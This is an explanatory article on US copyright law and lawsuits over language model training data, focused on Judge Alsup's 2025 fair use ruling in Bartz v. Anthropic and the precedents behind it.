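# Copyright lawsuits over language model training data and the ruling on destroyed print copies in Bartz v. Anthropic

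## Copyright, fair use and why training a language model involves copying

Authors, publishers and news organisations in the United States have sued the companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They usually allege that a company copied books or articles without permission to train a model. The companies mainly argue fair use, a defence in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Dozens of these suits were pending by May 2025, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

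Judges have had to apply a copyright statute from 1976 to AI training. The first US ruling on whether training a text-generating model is fair use came on June 23, 2025, in a case that three authors had brought against Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that training was fair use. He ruled that scanning purchased print books and discarding the paper was also fair use, though for a different reason. He refused to excuse the company's store of pirated books. Courts assess each act of copying separately, so all three rulings could apply to the same novel.

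### What the owner controls

Section 106 of the Copyright Act (*17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*) gives a copyright owner several exclusive rights, which only the owner may exercise or authorise others to exercise. Three of them matter for books and AI: the rights to reproduce the work in copies, to prepare derivative works from it, and to distribute copies to the public by sale, rental or lending. The others mostly concern public performance and display.

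A derivative work, such as a translation, film version or abridgment, recasts an existing work and must include some portion of it. Congress's notes on the statute, reprinted in *2010 US Code* (2010), give music inspired by a novel as an example of a work that would not normally infringe. Copyright protects the expression in a book, but anyone may use its ideas, facts and methods.

To make a case for infringement, an owner must show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work. The owner does not have to show profit, publication or lost sales. Someone who photocopies a whole novel has reproduced it, even if they lock the pages in a drawer and shred them a week later. To count as a copy, a reproduction must last for more than a "transitory" period. The U.S. Copyright Office contrasts two appeal rulings. In one, software that a technician loaded into a computer's working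 memory for long enough to diagnose faults counted as a copy. In the other, a video buffer that held each fragment for no more than 1.2 seconds did not. Almost everything people ordinarily call copying a file lasts long enough to count.

So every new copy needs either permission or a defence, and permission for one copy does not stretch to the next.

The first sale rule, in section 109(a), is one of the limits on the copyright owner's rights. Whoever owns a lawfully made copy may resell it, give it away or destroy it without owing the author anything. Second-hand bookshops depend on this rule, and so does a developer that buys used paperbacks in bulk. But the rule covers only the disposal of a particular copy and gives the buyer no right to make another. If a student buys a used textbook, photocopies it and resells the original, section 109(a) protects the resale but not the photocopying.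 Similarly, a developer that buys a book may destroy the paper copy but has to justify scanning it on some other ground.

### How training copies text

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The function works on numbers, so developers first convert text into tokens, which are numbers assigned to words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. In pre-training, the main phase of training, the model computes a probability for every possible next token in a passage, given the tokens before it. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. In the U.S. Copyright Office's example from *Pride and Prejudice*, the adjustment makes "people" more likely to follow "There are few". The program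 repeats this step across an enormous body of text. To generate text with the finished model, software picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After pre-training, developers usually run smaller rounds of training that teach the model to follow instructions or do particular tasks.

Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, and books make up a good part of it. Google researchers reported in 2022 that they had trained a model on more than two billion documents. Four million of these were books, which made up about a fifth of the data by size.

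Developers copy works well before training begins. They download the works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats, strip out headers and other unwanted text, and assemble filtered subsets. Each of these steps can produce another copy of the whole work. For training itself, developers copy the dataset again onto fast storage, and the computers load it in batches, which creates further temporary copies. Whether these temporary copies last long enough to count as copies under copyright law depends on the hardware and software, but this matters little because the earlier copies plainly do count. Anthropic told the court in Bartz that it could not practically estimate how many times it had copied each book.

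It is harder to say whether any copy survives after training. Google told the Copyright Office that a trained model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described the weights as strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that weights are numbers but does not think this settles the question, since a compressed image file is also a list of numbers. If a model can output a passage nearly word for word, and nobody supplied the passage in the prompt, then the passage must exist in some form in the weights. This is called memorisation, and researchers have since measured how much of it occurs. It matters legally because anyone who duplicates weights that contain a copy of a book also duplicates the book.

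Most commenters to the Copyright Office agreed, or did not dispute, that assembling a training dataset involves reproduction. The legal dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether that reproduction is fair use.

### The fair use defence

Section 107 of the U.S. Copyright Act provides that fair use of a work is not infringement. It gives criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples, and lists four factors that a court must consider. To see how the factors work, suppose a newspaper critic quotes three paragraphs of a new novel to argue that the prose is bad.

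The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. The critic quotes the novel to comment on it, which is a different purpose from the novelist's. The newspaper sells copies, which counts somewhat against the critic but does not decide the matter.

Under the second factor, the nature of the work, courts give more protection to imaginative writing than to factual writing, and more to unpublished work than to published work. A published novel is creative, so this factor leans towards the novelist, but it rarely decides a case.

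The third factor is the amount used, judged by both quantity and importance. Three paragraphs from a four-hundred-page mystery are a small part of the text, but they can still be important if they reveal the murderer. The U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* says that no set number of words or percentage of a work is safe. It adds that courts have sometimes ruled against a small taking because it was the "heart" of the work, and have sometimes accepted the copying of an entire work.

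The last factor is the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value. A review that quotes three paragraphs of a novel does not replace the novel. The review may put readers off, but copyright law does not protect authors from the effects of criticism. This factor concerns harm from copies that substitute for the original. Courts also consider how the market would be affected if everyone did the same thing.

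If the critic posts the whole novel online beneath the review, the fair use defence almost certainly fails. The review still comments on the novel, but the critic has copied all of it and given readers a free substitute. Judges weigh the four factors together, so a defendant can lose even when three of them favour fair use.

Much of the argument over AI concerns the word "transformative", which does not appear in section 107. Courts added it under the first factor. The Copyright Office defines a transformative use as one that adds something new, with a further purpose or different character, and does not substitute for the original. Transformativeness is a matter of degree, and courts weigh it against other considerations, such as commercial gain. The two sides describe the purpose of training at different levels. Meta told the Copyright Office that training serves to identify patterns of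 language across a broad body of text, which is nothing like what a reader does with a novel. The Association of American Publishers looked at what the product is for, and argued that unpaid use for training compels authors to subsidise it. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. A judge's choice between them largely decides the first factor and also influences the fourth.

Before it can judge fairness, a court also has to decide what counts as "the use". If a critic downloads a pirated copy of the novel, quotes from it and keeps the file permanently, the review is one use and keeping the file is arguably another. The Supreme Court held in a 2023 case about an Andy Warhol portrait that the same copying can be fair for one use and unfair for a different one. Anthropic argued in Bartz that everything it did with books was part of a single use, training. The authors said that building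 a library was a separate use, and a good deal of money depended on which side was right.

The developer, as defendant, must prove fair use, so missing evidence weakens its case. When Anthropic withheld information about which books it had used to train which models, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California counted the omission against the company.

### What infringement costs

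A copyright owner who wins can claim actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the infringement, but both are hard to calculate for one novel among millions of documents. At any time before final judgment, the owner can instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2025) sets these at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and the court decides the exact amount. The court may award up to $150,000 per work if the owner proves the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer proves it had no reason to think it was infringing.

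Statutory damages are awarded per work, so a novel brings one award whether it was copied five times or five hundred. The total therefore depends mainly on the number of different titles copied, and AI developers copy a great many.

| Works infringed | Minimum, ordinary case | Maximum, ordinary case | Maximum if wilful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $750 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 1,000 | $750,000 | $30 million | $150 million |
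| 1,000,000 | $750 million | $30 billion | $150 billion |

US copyright law requires courts to remit statutory damages for staff of non-profit libraries, archives and educational institutions who copied in the reasonable belief that it was fair use. Commercial developers with the same belief are not exempt, though it may help them resist a finding of wilfulness. Under section 503, the court can also order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to reproduce them. A copyright owner who could show that a model's weights contained a copy of a book might ask the court to order the model destroyed.

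### Summary judgment, class actions and precedent

Alsup decided the fair use questions in Bartz on summary judgment, a ruling without trial. A judge may grant summary judgment only if the facts that matter are undisputed, and must resolve any doubt about the evidence in favour of the side that did not ask for it. Alsup therefore assumed, as the authors contended, that Anthropic's models had memorised their books, and still ruled for Anthropic on training. Fair use suits the procedure fairly well because the judge decides the legal question and a jury is needed only for disputed facts underlying it. If a judge refuses summary judgment, the issue goes to trial, where the side that asked for it can still win.

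The authors filed Bartz as a proposed class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people with the same grievance. It becomes a class action only if the judge certifies the class, after finding among other things that the claims are similar enough to try together. Members then normally receive notice and a chance to leave, and the outcome binds those who stay. Certification can greatly increase the potential damages when they are awarded per work. Three authors with nine books between them could win at most $1.35 million, while damages for a class covering a million titles would start at $750 million. In Bartz, the fair use ruling came before certification. When Anthropic asked for a pause in the case in August 2025, Alsup (2025) noted that the company had won only against the named plaintiffs.

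A ruling's effect beyond its own parties depends on which court made it. Federal trials take place in district courts, and a district judge's order does not bind other judges, even in the same district. The courts of appeals are above the district courts, and most of them cover a group of states called a circuit. California is in the Ninth Circuit, New York in the Second and Delaware in the Third. A published ruling by a court of appeals binds every district court in its circuit. Courts elsewhere may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. Supreme Court rulings bind all of these courts.

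The Bartz order deals with both binding and persuasive authority. The plaintiffs cited a decision of the federal district court in Delaware, in which Judge Stephanos Bibas had rejected fair use for an AI legal research tool. Alsup was not bound by that decision and declined to follow it because its facts were too different. He was bound by earlier Ninth Circuit rulings, so he had to explain at length why they did not help Anthropic's case for its pirated copies. Bartz itself is only persuasive authority, even in California.

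## What courts had decided about copying whole works before the AI cases, 1992 to 2024

Before authors sued AI developers, federal courts had spent thirty years deciding when a company could copy entire works for its own purposes. Game makers had copied rivals' software, search engines had copied photographs, and Google had scanned more than twenty million library books. The copier usually won, so AI developers cite these cases, but authors also cite them for the conditions that the judges attached.

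### Campbell and transformative purpose

The modern fair use test comes from a dispute over a crude parody of Roy Orbison's ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman", which the rap group 2 Live Crew wrote in 1989. The song's owner, Acuff-Rose Music, refused permission, but the group released the parody anyway and sold nearly a quarter of a million copies before Acuff-Rose sued. The Sixth Circuit ruled against the group, largely because its use was commercial. The court relied on a sentence in an earlier Supreme Court opinion on home video recording, stating that every commercial use is presumptively unfair.

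In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the presumption that commercial use is unfair, because news reporting and most of the Copyright Act's other examples of fair use are usually done for profit. The Court instead asked how transformative the new work was, and gave the word the definition that courts still use. The more transformative the work, the less its commercial nature counts against fair use.

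The justices then tied the other factors to that question. 2 Live Crew had taken the song's first line and opening bass riff, arguably the heart of it. But a parody works only if listeners recognise the original, so a parodist may take the memorable part. How much anyone may copy depends on the purpose of the copying. The justices counted market harm only when the parody served as a substitute for the original, so a parody may destroy demand for the original by the same means as a bad review.

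Several points in *Campbell* help AI developers. A profit motive does not rule out fair use, and neither does a failed request for permission, because a use that is otherwise fair needs no permission. In a footnote, the justices added that a court need not ban a work that oversteps fair use, since damages may protect the owner sufficiently. A company could cite that footnote to oppose an order to destroy a model.

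Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994) also helps authors. The Supreme Court sent the case back without ruling that 2 Live Crew's parody was fair use, because the group had the burden of proof and had offered no evidence about the market for a non-parody rap version of the song. The Court looked for a reason to borrow from that particular work. A parodist has such a reason, but someone who copies only "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh" has a much weaker claim to fair use. A language model does not comment on the novels in its training data, so authors can argue that its developer has this weaker claim.

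*Campbell* was about a new song. Over the next two decades, judges also applied the word "transformative" to copies that added nothing to a work but served a new purpose. Jane Ginsburg (2015), a copyright scholar at Columbia, objected that the word's meaning had changed. Judge Pierre Leval had coined "transformative use" in a 1990 article about later authors who put their own labour into reworking selections from earlier books. By 2015, Ginsburg wrote, a defendant whose use a court called transformative was almost sure to win the case, particularly in the Second Circuit.

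### Copying software to learn how it works

The Ninth Circuit had accepted wholesale copying two years before *Campbell*. Accolade, a game company, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. It considered a licence but gave up because Sega insisted on being the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games. Sega sold its programs only as object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. So Accolade bought a console and three game cartridges, converted the programs into code that people can read, and compared the printouts to work out what the console required. Its engineers put the requirements into a manual and used it to write Accolade's own games. According to Accolade, the only Sega code in those games was a file of 20 to 25 bytes, in programs of at least 500,000 bytes.

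In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (1992), Judge Stephen Reinhardt held that the printouts and working files Accolade made while disassembling Sega's programs could infringe even if its finished games did not. Language model developers therefore cannot dismiss training copies as an internal step that no customer sees, and they need a defence. Accolade's defence was fair use, which succeeded because disassembly was the only way to reach the parts of the programs that copyright does not protect, and Accolade had a legitimate reason to want them. Forbidding disassembly would have given Sega a monopoly over how its console worked, which only a patent can confer. Reinhardt counted the copying of entire programs against Accolade but gave it very little weight because the eventual use was so limited.

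Judge Reinhardt's treatment of the market in Sega v. Accolade may matter even more for AI. Accolade's games competed with Sega's, and Sega might lose some sales. Reinhardt distinguished copying that takes over the market for a particular work from copying that lets someone enter the market with different works of the same type. He treated the additional games as a public benefit, the creative growth that copyright exists to encourage. AI developers can make the same argument when authors complain that models will fill the market with competing books.

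Eight years later the same court extended the ruling to Connectix, whose software let people play PlayStation games on a computer. Its engineers bought a PlayStation, extracted its operating software (the BIOS) from a chip, and copied it into memory every time they started their machines. Sony argued that they could have done the job with fewer copies. In *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix Corporation*, Judge William Canby (2000) wrote that the method had to be necessary but that the number of times they used it did not matter, because counting copies would only push engineers towards less efficient solutions. That reasoning favors a company like Anthropic, which copied each book more times than it could estimate. Canby called the Connectix product "modestly transformative" and accepted that Sony might lose some console sales to it.

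The reasoning in these cases does not extend easily to novels. In both cases, the court excused the copying because functional ideas were locked inside code that people could not read, whereas anyone can read a novel and take its ideas without copying a page. The court also said in both cases that software of this kind gets less protection than traditional literary works. And Accolade wanted to learn how a console started up, while a developer training a model wants good prose, which copyright protects.

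The source of the copies can also matter. Accolade and Connectix bought theirs. In *Atari v. Nintendo*, which the Federal Circuit decided a few weeks before *Sega*, Atari's lawyers had obtained Nintendo's source code from the Copyright Office by falsely claiming to need it for a lawsuit. The court held that this defeated Atari's fair use defence, a ruling that authors favour. Ralph Tener's *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering* (1993) summarises the ruling as holding that the illicit copy "taints" reverse engineering that would otherwise have been fair use.

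*Connectix* is less helpful to them. One engineer had downloaded a complete copy of the BIOS from the internet, and the team started work on it before noticing that it was the Japanese version. Sony argued that the download alone justified a ban on the product. Canby disagreed because the downloaded copy had played little or no part in the finished software. If the download was an infringement, Sony could collect damages for it, even though the product was lawful. Canby thus treated the download and the product as separate questions, and Alsup divided *Bartz* in much the same way 25 years later.

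### Search engines that copy everything and show a little

After the software cases, courts considered search engines that copied whole photographs and books. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), photographer Leslie Kelly sued an image search engine that copied his pictures at full size, made thumbnails and then deleted the full-size copies. The Ninth Circuit held that the thumbnails were fair use. Kelly's photographs were meant to be looked at, while the thumbnails helped people find pictures and were too low in resolution to replace the originals.

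In the harder case of *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the plaintiff sold photographs of nude models. Google's search engine made and showed thumbnails of copies that other websites had posted without permission. Perfect 10 also sold small versions for mobile phones, which a thumbnail could in principle replace. The Ninth Circuit still sided with Google on fair use, and noted that the trial judge had not found that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone.

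Developers cite *Perfect 10* to argue that an unlawful source does not rule out fair use. In Bartz, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read the case more narrowly, noting that Google came across pirated pictures while indexing the entire web, kept only reduced versions, and immediately used them to point to the pages they came from. Google had not sought out pirated pictures to avoid paying for them.

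The Second Circuit decided the leading cases on copying books. Several research universities let Google scan their collections, then pooled the digital copies in a repository, HathiTrust. It had 80 member institutions and more than ten million works, according to Rebecca Tushnet's *Success has many copies* (2014). The public could search for a word and get page numbers and a count, but no text.

In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit held that copying entire books to make them searchable by word was fair use. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, the court reasoned that the result of a word search differs in purpose, expression and meaning from the page it comes from. The court separately approved giving the full text to readers with print disabilities such as blindness. It did not decide whether the libraries could keep copies for preservation. The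 library association ARL (2014) reported that the judges sent that issue back to the lower court to determine whether the plaintiffs had the right to sue over it.

### Google Books and the text that reached the public

Google's own service went further than HathiTrust's because it was commercial and showed some of the text. Three authors and the Authors Guild sued in 2005, and the Second Circuit ruled against them in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). Leval wrote the opinion and said at the outset that the case tested the boundaries of fair use.

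A user who searched for a word saw up to three snippets, each normally an eighth of a page. Google built in several limits:

- Repeating a search, or running it from another computer, brought up the same three snippets.
- For any one search term, a page never yielded more than one snippet.
- One snippet on every page, and one whole page in every ten, stayed permanently hidden. Together these made up about 22% of a book.
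- Dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems had no snippets at all, since one snippet might be all the reader wanted.

The authors' lawyers tried to get around the system's limits by paying researchers to spend weeks running searches on the plaintiffs' books. The researchers never got as much as 16% of any book, and the text they got was mostly scattered at random. Leval remarked that even 100% of a book's words, arranged alphabetically, would be a poor substitute for the book. He said a coherent block amounting to 16% would raise a different question, which he left open.

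Google had still copied every page of every book. Leval answered that the amount taken is a fair use factor because it bears on market harm, since a longer extract is usually more likely to replace the original. If the copier keeps the full copy from the public, a court can learn little about lost sales from its length, so the amount made available to the public is the better measure. Google also needed the whole text, because a search of half a book cannot reliably show whether a word appears in it.

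Leval accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets. His example was a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds "1921" in a snippet, and never buys the biography. But the student has taken a fact, which the biographer does not own. A loss counts against fair use only if it is significant and comes from readers getting the author's expression for free.

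The authors also argued that Google had harmed a licensing market. They pointed to existing licensing schemes and to a proposed settlement in their case, under which Google would have paid for much wider use. The trial judge had rejected that settlement in 2011 as unfair to absent authors. The Second Circuit found the comparison unhelpful because those deals let people read substantial parts of a book. Authors have no exclusive right to supply information about their books, so they could not charge Google for supplying it.

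Google Books is probably the best precedent the developers have. A profit-seeking company copied millions of books in full, without permission, and won on every claim. But the court's reasoning also limits how far the case helps them. Judge Leval called the search function highly transformative because it gave people information about the books. A language model also draws on statistical patterns in books, but it uses them to generate text, some of which may compete with those books. Leval stressed that the result depended on how Google had built the snippet feature at the time. He wrote that the plaintiffs' claim would have been strong if Google had made the digitised books themselves available to the public.

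Google also borrowed its books from libraries and kept the scans on servers cut off from the public internet. The authors argued that hackers could steal the files and flood the market with free copies. Leval thought this argument was sound in theory and rejected it only because Google had proved that its security was good. A developer that kept millions of books on loosely guarded internal drives would have a harder time answering the same argument.

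### New technology in Oracle, separate uses in Warhol

The Supreme Court returned to fair use twice before the AI rulings, and the two decisions pull in different directions.

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held, six to two, that Google's copying of part of Java, a widely used programming platform, was fair use. Google wanted Java programmers to write apps for its Android phones. It copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code", the labels that programmers use to call up ready-made functions, and wrote its own code for the functions themselves. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that Google had taken only what programmers needed to apply their existing skills on a new kind of device. He weighed the public benefits of the copying as well as Oracle's lost revenue, and declined to decide more than the case required because technology was changing so fast.

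AI developers cite *Oracle* to argue that moving material into a new technological setting can be transformative, and that a judge may consider the public benefit. These arguments are weaker for novels, which are at the core of copyright, because Breyer placed declaring code further from that core than most computer programs. Google had also copied only around 0.4% of the Java interface, so the case offers little guidance on copying whole works.

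In *Bartz*, Anthropic also tried to use *Oracle* by suggesting that Google had started from stolen copies. Judge Alsup, who had presided over the *Oracle* trial, called that description misleading and explained that the dispute had never been about how Google obtained Java. However, the Supreme Court expressed doubt in *Oracle* about whether a copier's bad faith matters to fair use, which makes *Atari* a weaker authority than it appears.

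A case two years later concerned Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist use her 1981 photograph of Prince as a reference for one illustration. Warhol, the artist, made a series from it. When Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation licensed an orange version to the magazine's owner for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing. The foundation argued that the portrait was transformative because Warhol's style had given the photograph a new meaning.

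In *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that adding something new does not by itself make copying fair use. The Court reasoned that almost any copying adds something, so a looser rule would take away owners' right to control derivative works such as film adaptations. It looked instead at how far the purpose of the new use differed from that of the original. In this case, Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's portrait were both pictures of Prince for a magazine story about him.

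The words "in this instance" limited the ruling to the 2016 licence. The justices offered no view on whether Warhol had infringed by making the portraits or whether a museum could show them. In an AI case, a judge can therefore look separately at downloading a book, storing it, training on it and selling access to the model. A developer can no longer rely on an impressive final product to justify each earlier step. *Warhol* also addressed part of Ginsburg's complaint, because a court that finds some transformation now has to ask how much there is and weigh it against commercial purpose.

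The decision does not always favour authors. In Bartz, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read it to mean that judges should look at what a copier objectively did with a work and ignore what the copier intended. That rule helps a developer whose use of a novel is different enough from reading it.

Neither decision settled how courts should treat a market in licences for the disputed use. Glynn Lunney, a law professor looking back on thirty years of transformative use, argues that where owners have already licensed the precise use, courts should tend to find infringement and so support that market. A market in licences for AI training was just appearing in 2023, when OpenAI signed deals with the Associated Press in July and the publisher Axel Springer in December. Developers answer that nobody needs a licence for a fair use, and that owners cannot create a right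 over a use by selling licences for it.

### The first generative-AI suits, 2023 and 2024

Programmers opened the litigation in November 2022 by suing GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a tool that writes code. Artists, authors, music companies and newspapers followed. The main early suits in the United States were these:

| Filed | Who sued | Defendant | Copying at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
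| January 2023 | Sarah Andersen and two other artists | Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt | Images from the web, for training image generators |
| February 2023 | Getty Images | Stability AI | More than 12 million photographs |
| June and July 2023 | Paul Tremblay, Mona Awad, Sarah Silverman and other authors | OpenAI | Books, allegedly from shadow libraries |
| July 2023 | Richard Kadrey, Silverman and Christopher Golden | Meta | Books used to train the Llama models |
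| September 2023 | Authors Guild, with John Grisham, George R. R. Martin and others | OpenAI | Books |
| October 2023 | Concord, Universal and other music publishers | Anthropic | Song lyrics, in training and in Claude's answers |
| December 2023 | *The New York Times* | Microsoft, OpenAI | Millions of articles, in training and in answers |
| April 2024 | Eight newspapers, including the *Chicago Tribune* | Microsoft, OpenAI | Articles, in training and in answers |
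| June 2024 | Universal, Sony and Warner record labels | Suno, Udio | Sound recordings, for training music generators |
| August 2024 | Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson | Anthropic | Books, for a stored library and for training |

The plaintiffs differ most in what they allege about the models' output. The *Times* and the music publishers alleged that chatbots repeated their articles and lyrics nearly word for word. Under Leval's approach, this is the stronger claim because it concerns text that reaches the public. Most book authors could show only that their books had been copied for training. To make a claim about output too, some argued that everything a model writes is an infringing derivative of everything it trained on. Judges in California rejected that theory in two cases, in November 2023 and February 2024, because the authors had not shown that any output resembled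 their books. The claims about copying for training continued.

By the end of 2024, no US court had decided whether training a generative model was fair use. Thomson Reuters's 2020 lawsuit against the legal research company Ross Intelligence was still pending, but Ross's tool found court opinions and did not write text. None of the older appeals involved a defendant that had built its product on books from a shadow library. In their original complaint, the Bartz plaintiffs accused Anthropic of pirating books for its library as well as copying them to train Claude.

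## How Anthropic gathered its books, and the ruling that training was fair use, June 2025

The nine books at issue in *Bartz* were four novels by Andrea Bartz, two works of non-fiction by Charles Graeber and three by Kirk Wallace Johnson. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California began his order with how Anthropic had acquired those books and millions of others. He accepted the authors' version of any disputed fact, as summary judgment required.

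### Seven million downloads, then millions of paper books

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. That January or February, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a shadow library (an online collection of books copied without permission). In July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books in many places but preferred to steal them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

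The total of just over seven million is the number of copies, and many titles appear more than once. Anthropic held 22 pirated copies of six of the plaintiffs' nine books, including five of Graeber's *The Good Nurse* and one of Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*.

As it trained successive models, Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. It also became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to get "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. That spring Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licensing books for training, then let the conversations lapse. Another large technology company soon signed such a licence with a major publisher.

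Turvey's team instead wrote to distributors and retailers and spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned each book into a PDF with searchable text and threw the paper away. All nine of the plaintiffs' books went through this process, including the six that Anthropic had already pirated.

The pirated and scanned files went into what Alsup called the central library. Anthropic's staff called it a "research library" or a "generalized data area", planned to keep everything in it forever, and built tools for searching it. Hundreds of engineers could open the books.

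### Four kinds of copy on the way into a model

Anthropic's engineers trained its models on selections from the library rather than all of it. They looked at which languages, subjects and famous authors it included, chose the sets of books they thought best for a particular model, and compared the results of using more, fewer or different books. They trained two models on different selections of the scanned books, each a fraction of the total. The engineers came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly, because Claude's customers wanted accurate and compelling prose. One internal document described the goal as writing "an editor would approve of".

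For each book that the engineers chose for a model, Anthropic made four kinds of training copy:

1. A working copy, which engineers made from the library file and placed in the training set.
2. A cleaned copy, without headers, footers, page numbers and other repeated or low-value text. Anthropic could also delete duplicate books at this stage.
3. A tokenised copy, in which software had shortened some words ("studying" to "study") and converted the text into tokens. The computers copied this version again and again during training.
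4. A "compressed" copy inside the finished model. The authors argued that each model had memorised their books so thoroughly that it could have recited them almost word for word.

Alsup assumed that the compressed copy existed but made no finding on it. In its motion for summary judgment, Anthropic (2025) had said that it wanted Claude to learn general patterns, such as "dog" being closer to "puppy" than to "smartphone", and that memorising training text was a fault that made models worse at this. The authors answered with an exhibit stating that the models memorised "A LOT, like A LOT". By assuming that the authors were right, Alsup could rule on training without a trial about what the weights contained.

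### The Herd and The Spare Room

Two of Bartz's novels show how the ruling applied. Anthropic had five pirated copies of *The Herd*, from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought the novel in print, scanned it and discarded the paper. *The Spare Room* came out in 2023, after the downloads, and appears only among the scanned books.

Alsup ruled for Anthropic on every question he decided about *The Spare Room*. He held that it was fair use to scan the purchased book and replace the print copy with a digital one, which he called a format change. Any training copies made from the scan were also fair use. He declined to rule on copies that engineers had made from the scan for other purposes, because Anthropic had disclosed so little about them, so Bartz could still object to those.

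The scan of *The Herd* was fair use, and so were any training copies, even those that engineers made from a pirated file. The five pirated files were not fair use, and the later purchase of the book did not cancel Anthropic's liability for them. Anthropic could therefore owe Bartz damages for a pirated file in its library but nothing for training Claude on a copy of that file.

Nobody outside the case can trace either novel any further. Alsup did not say which models had trained on which books, only that at least one book by each author had gone through every stage from the library to a finished model. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet showing the mix of data used to train various models, but took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still fighting over it when Alsup ruled.

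### One use or three

In its motion, Anthropic asked Alsup to decide only whether using the plaintiffs' books to train language models was fair use. The company argued that the source of the books was irrelevant and that "intermediate" copies made to study language were a standard example of fair use. If Alsup had agreed, a finding that training was transformative would also have covered the downloads and the scanning.

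The authors treated the library as a use in its own right and objected separately to the scanning. *Bartz book authors oppose Anthropic's summary judgment motion on fair use* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, noted that authors suing Meta were making the same argument about downloads.

Alsup followed *Warhol* and looked at each use separately. He wrote that Google's thumbnails in *Perfect 10* had one use, while its scans of library books had several. The two sides argued most about *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a case from the 1990s. The oil company Texaco had paid for the scientific articles in its central library, but its researchers infringed copyright when they photocopied articles for their own desk collections. Copying an article for use in the laboratory might have been fair, but the researchers rarely did that.

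The evidence about Anthropic's library fitted that pattern. The company had never trained on some of the pirated books, and it kept books after deciding never to train on them again. Turvey said the library was for research and for informing the company's products. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyers also conceded that fair use would not excuse someone who kept pirated copies for purposes beyond the fair one. Alsup concluded that the library was a use in its own right. He then separated the purchased books from the pirated ones because they raised different legal issues, which left him with three uses to judge.

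| Factor | Training copies | Purchased print books, scanned | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and character | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| 2. Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| 3. Amount used | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| 4. Effect on the market | For fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use, for a different reason | Not fair use; trial ordered |

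The U.S. Copyright Office lists the outcome of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* as a "mixed result" in its index of fair use decisions.

Two days later, another judge of the same court disputed Alsup's decision to judge the uses separately. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit brought by authors, Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that downloading a book is a different use from training on it. But he held that a court must judge the download in light of its ultimate purpose, and he cited Alsup's order as taking the opposite view.

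Some of the difference comes from the facts. Meta's employees testified that they knew of no downloads that had not gone into training or related experiments, while Anthropic's own documents described a permanent, general-purpose store. Even so, Alsup's approach has the odd consequence that Anthropic might have been better off if it had trained on every book and then deleted the files, because the books it copied and never trained on made its case worse. Alsup doubted that training on every book and deleting the files would have excused the piracy, but he did not need to decide.

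### Why training was fair use

On the first factor, the purpose of the use, Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative" because it produced a model that could write new text in response to new text. The authors argued that the company had wanted the creative parts of their books and had trained its models to memorise them. Alsup replied that even if that were true, Claude had given the public none of that expression, only grammar, composition and style drawn from thousands of works. He reasoned that a person who memorised the modern classics and wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe copyright.

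The authors also relied on the Delaware ruling against Ross Intelligence, which Alsup did not follow because Ross's tool did not generate new text. The Third Circuit affirmed the Delaware ruling in September 2026, according to *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026), a paper on translators' rights in AI training.

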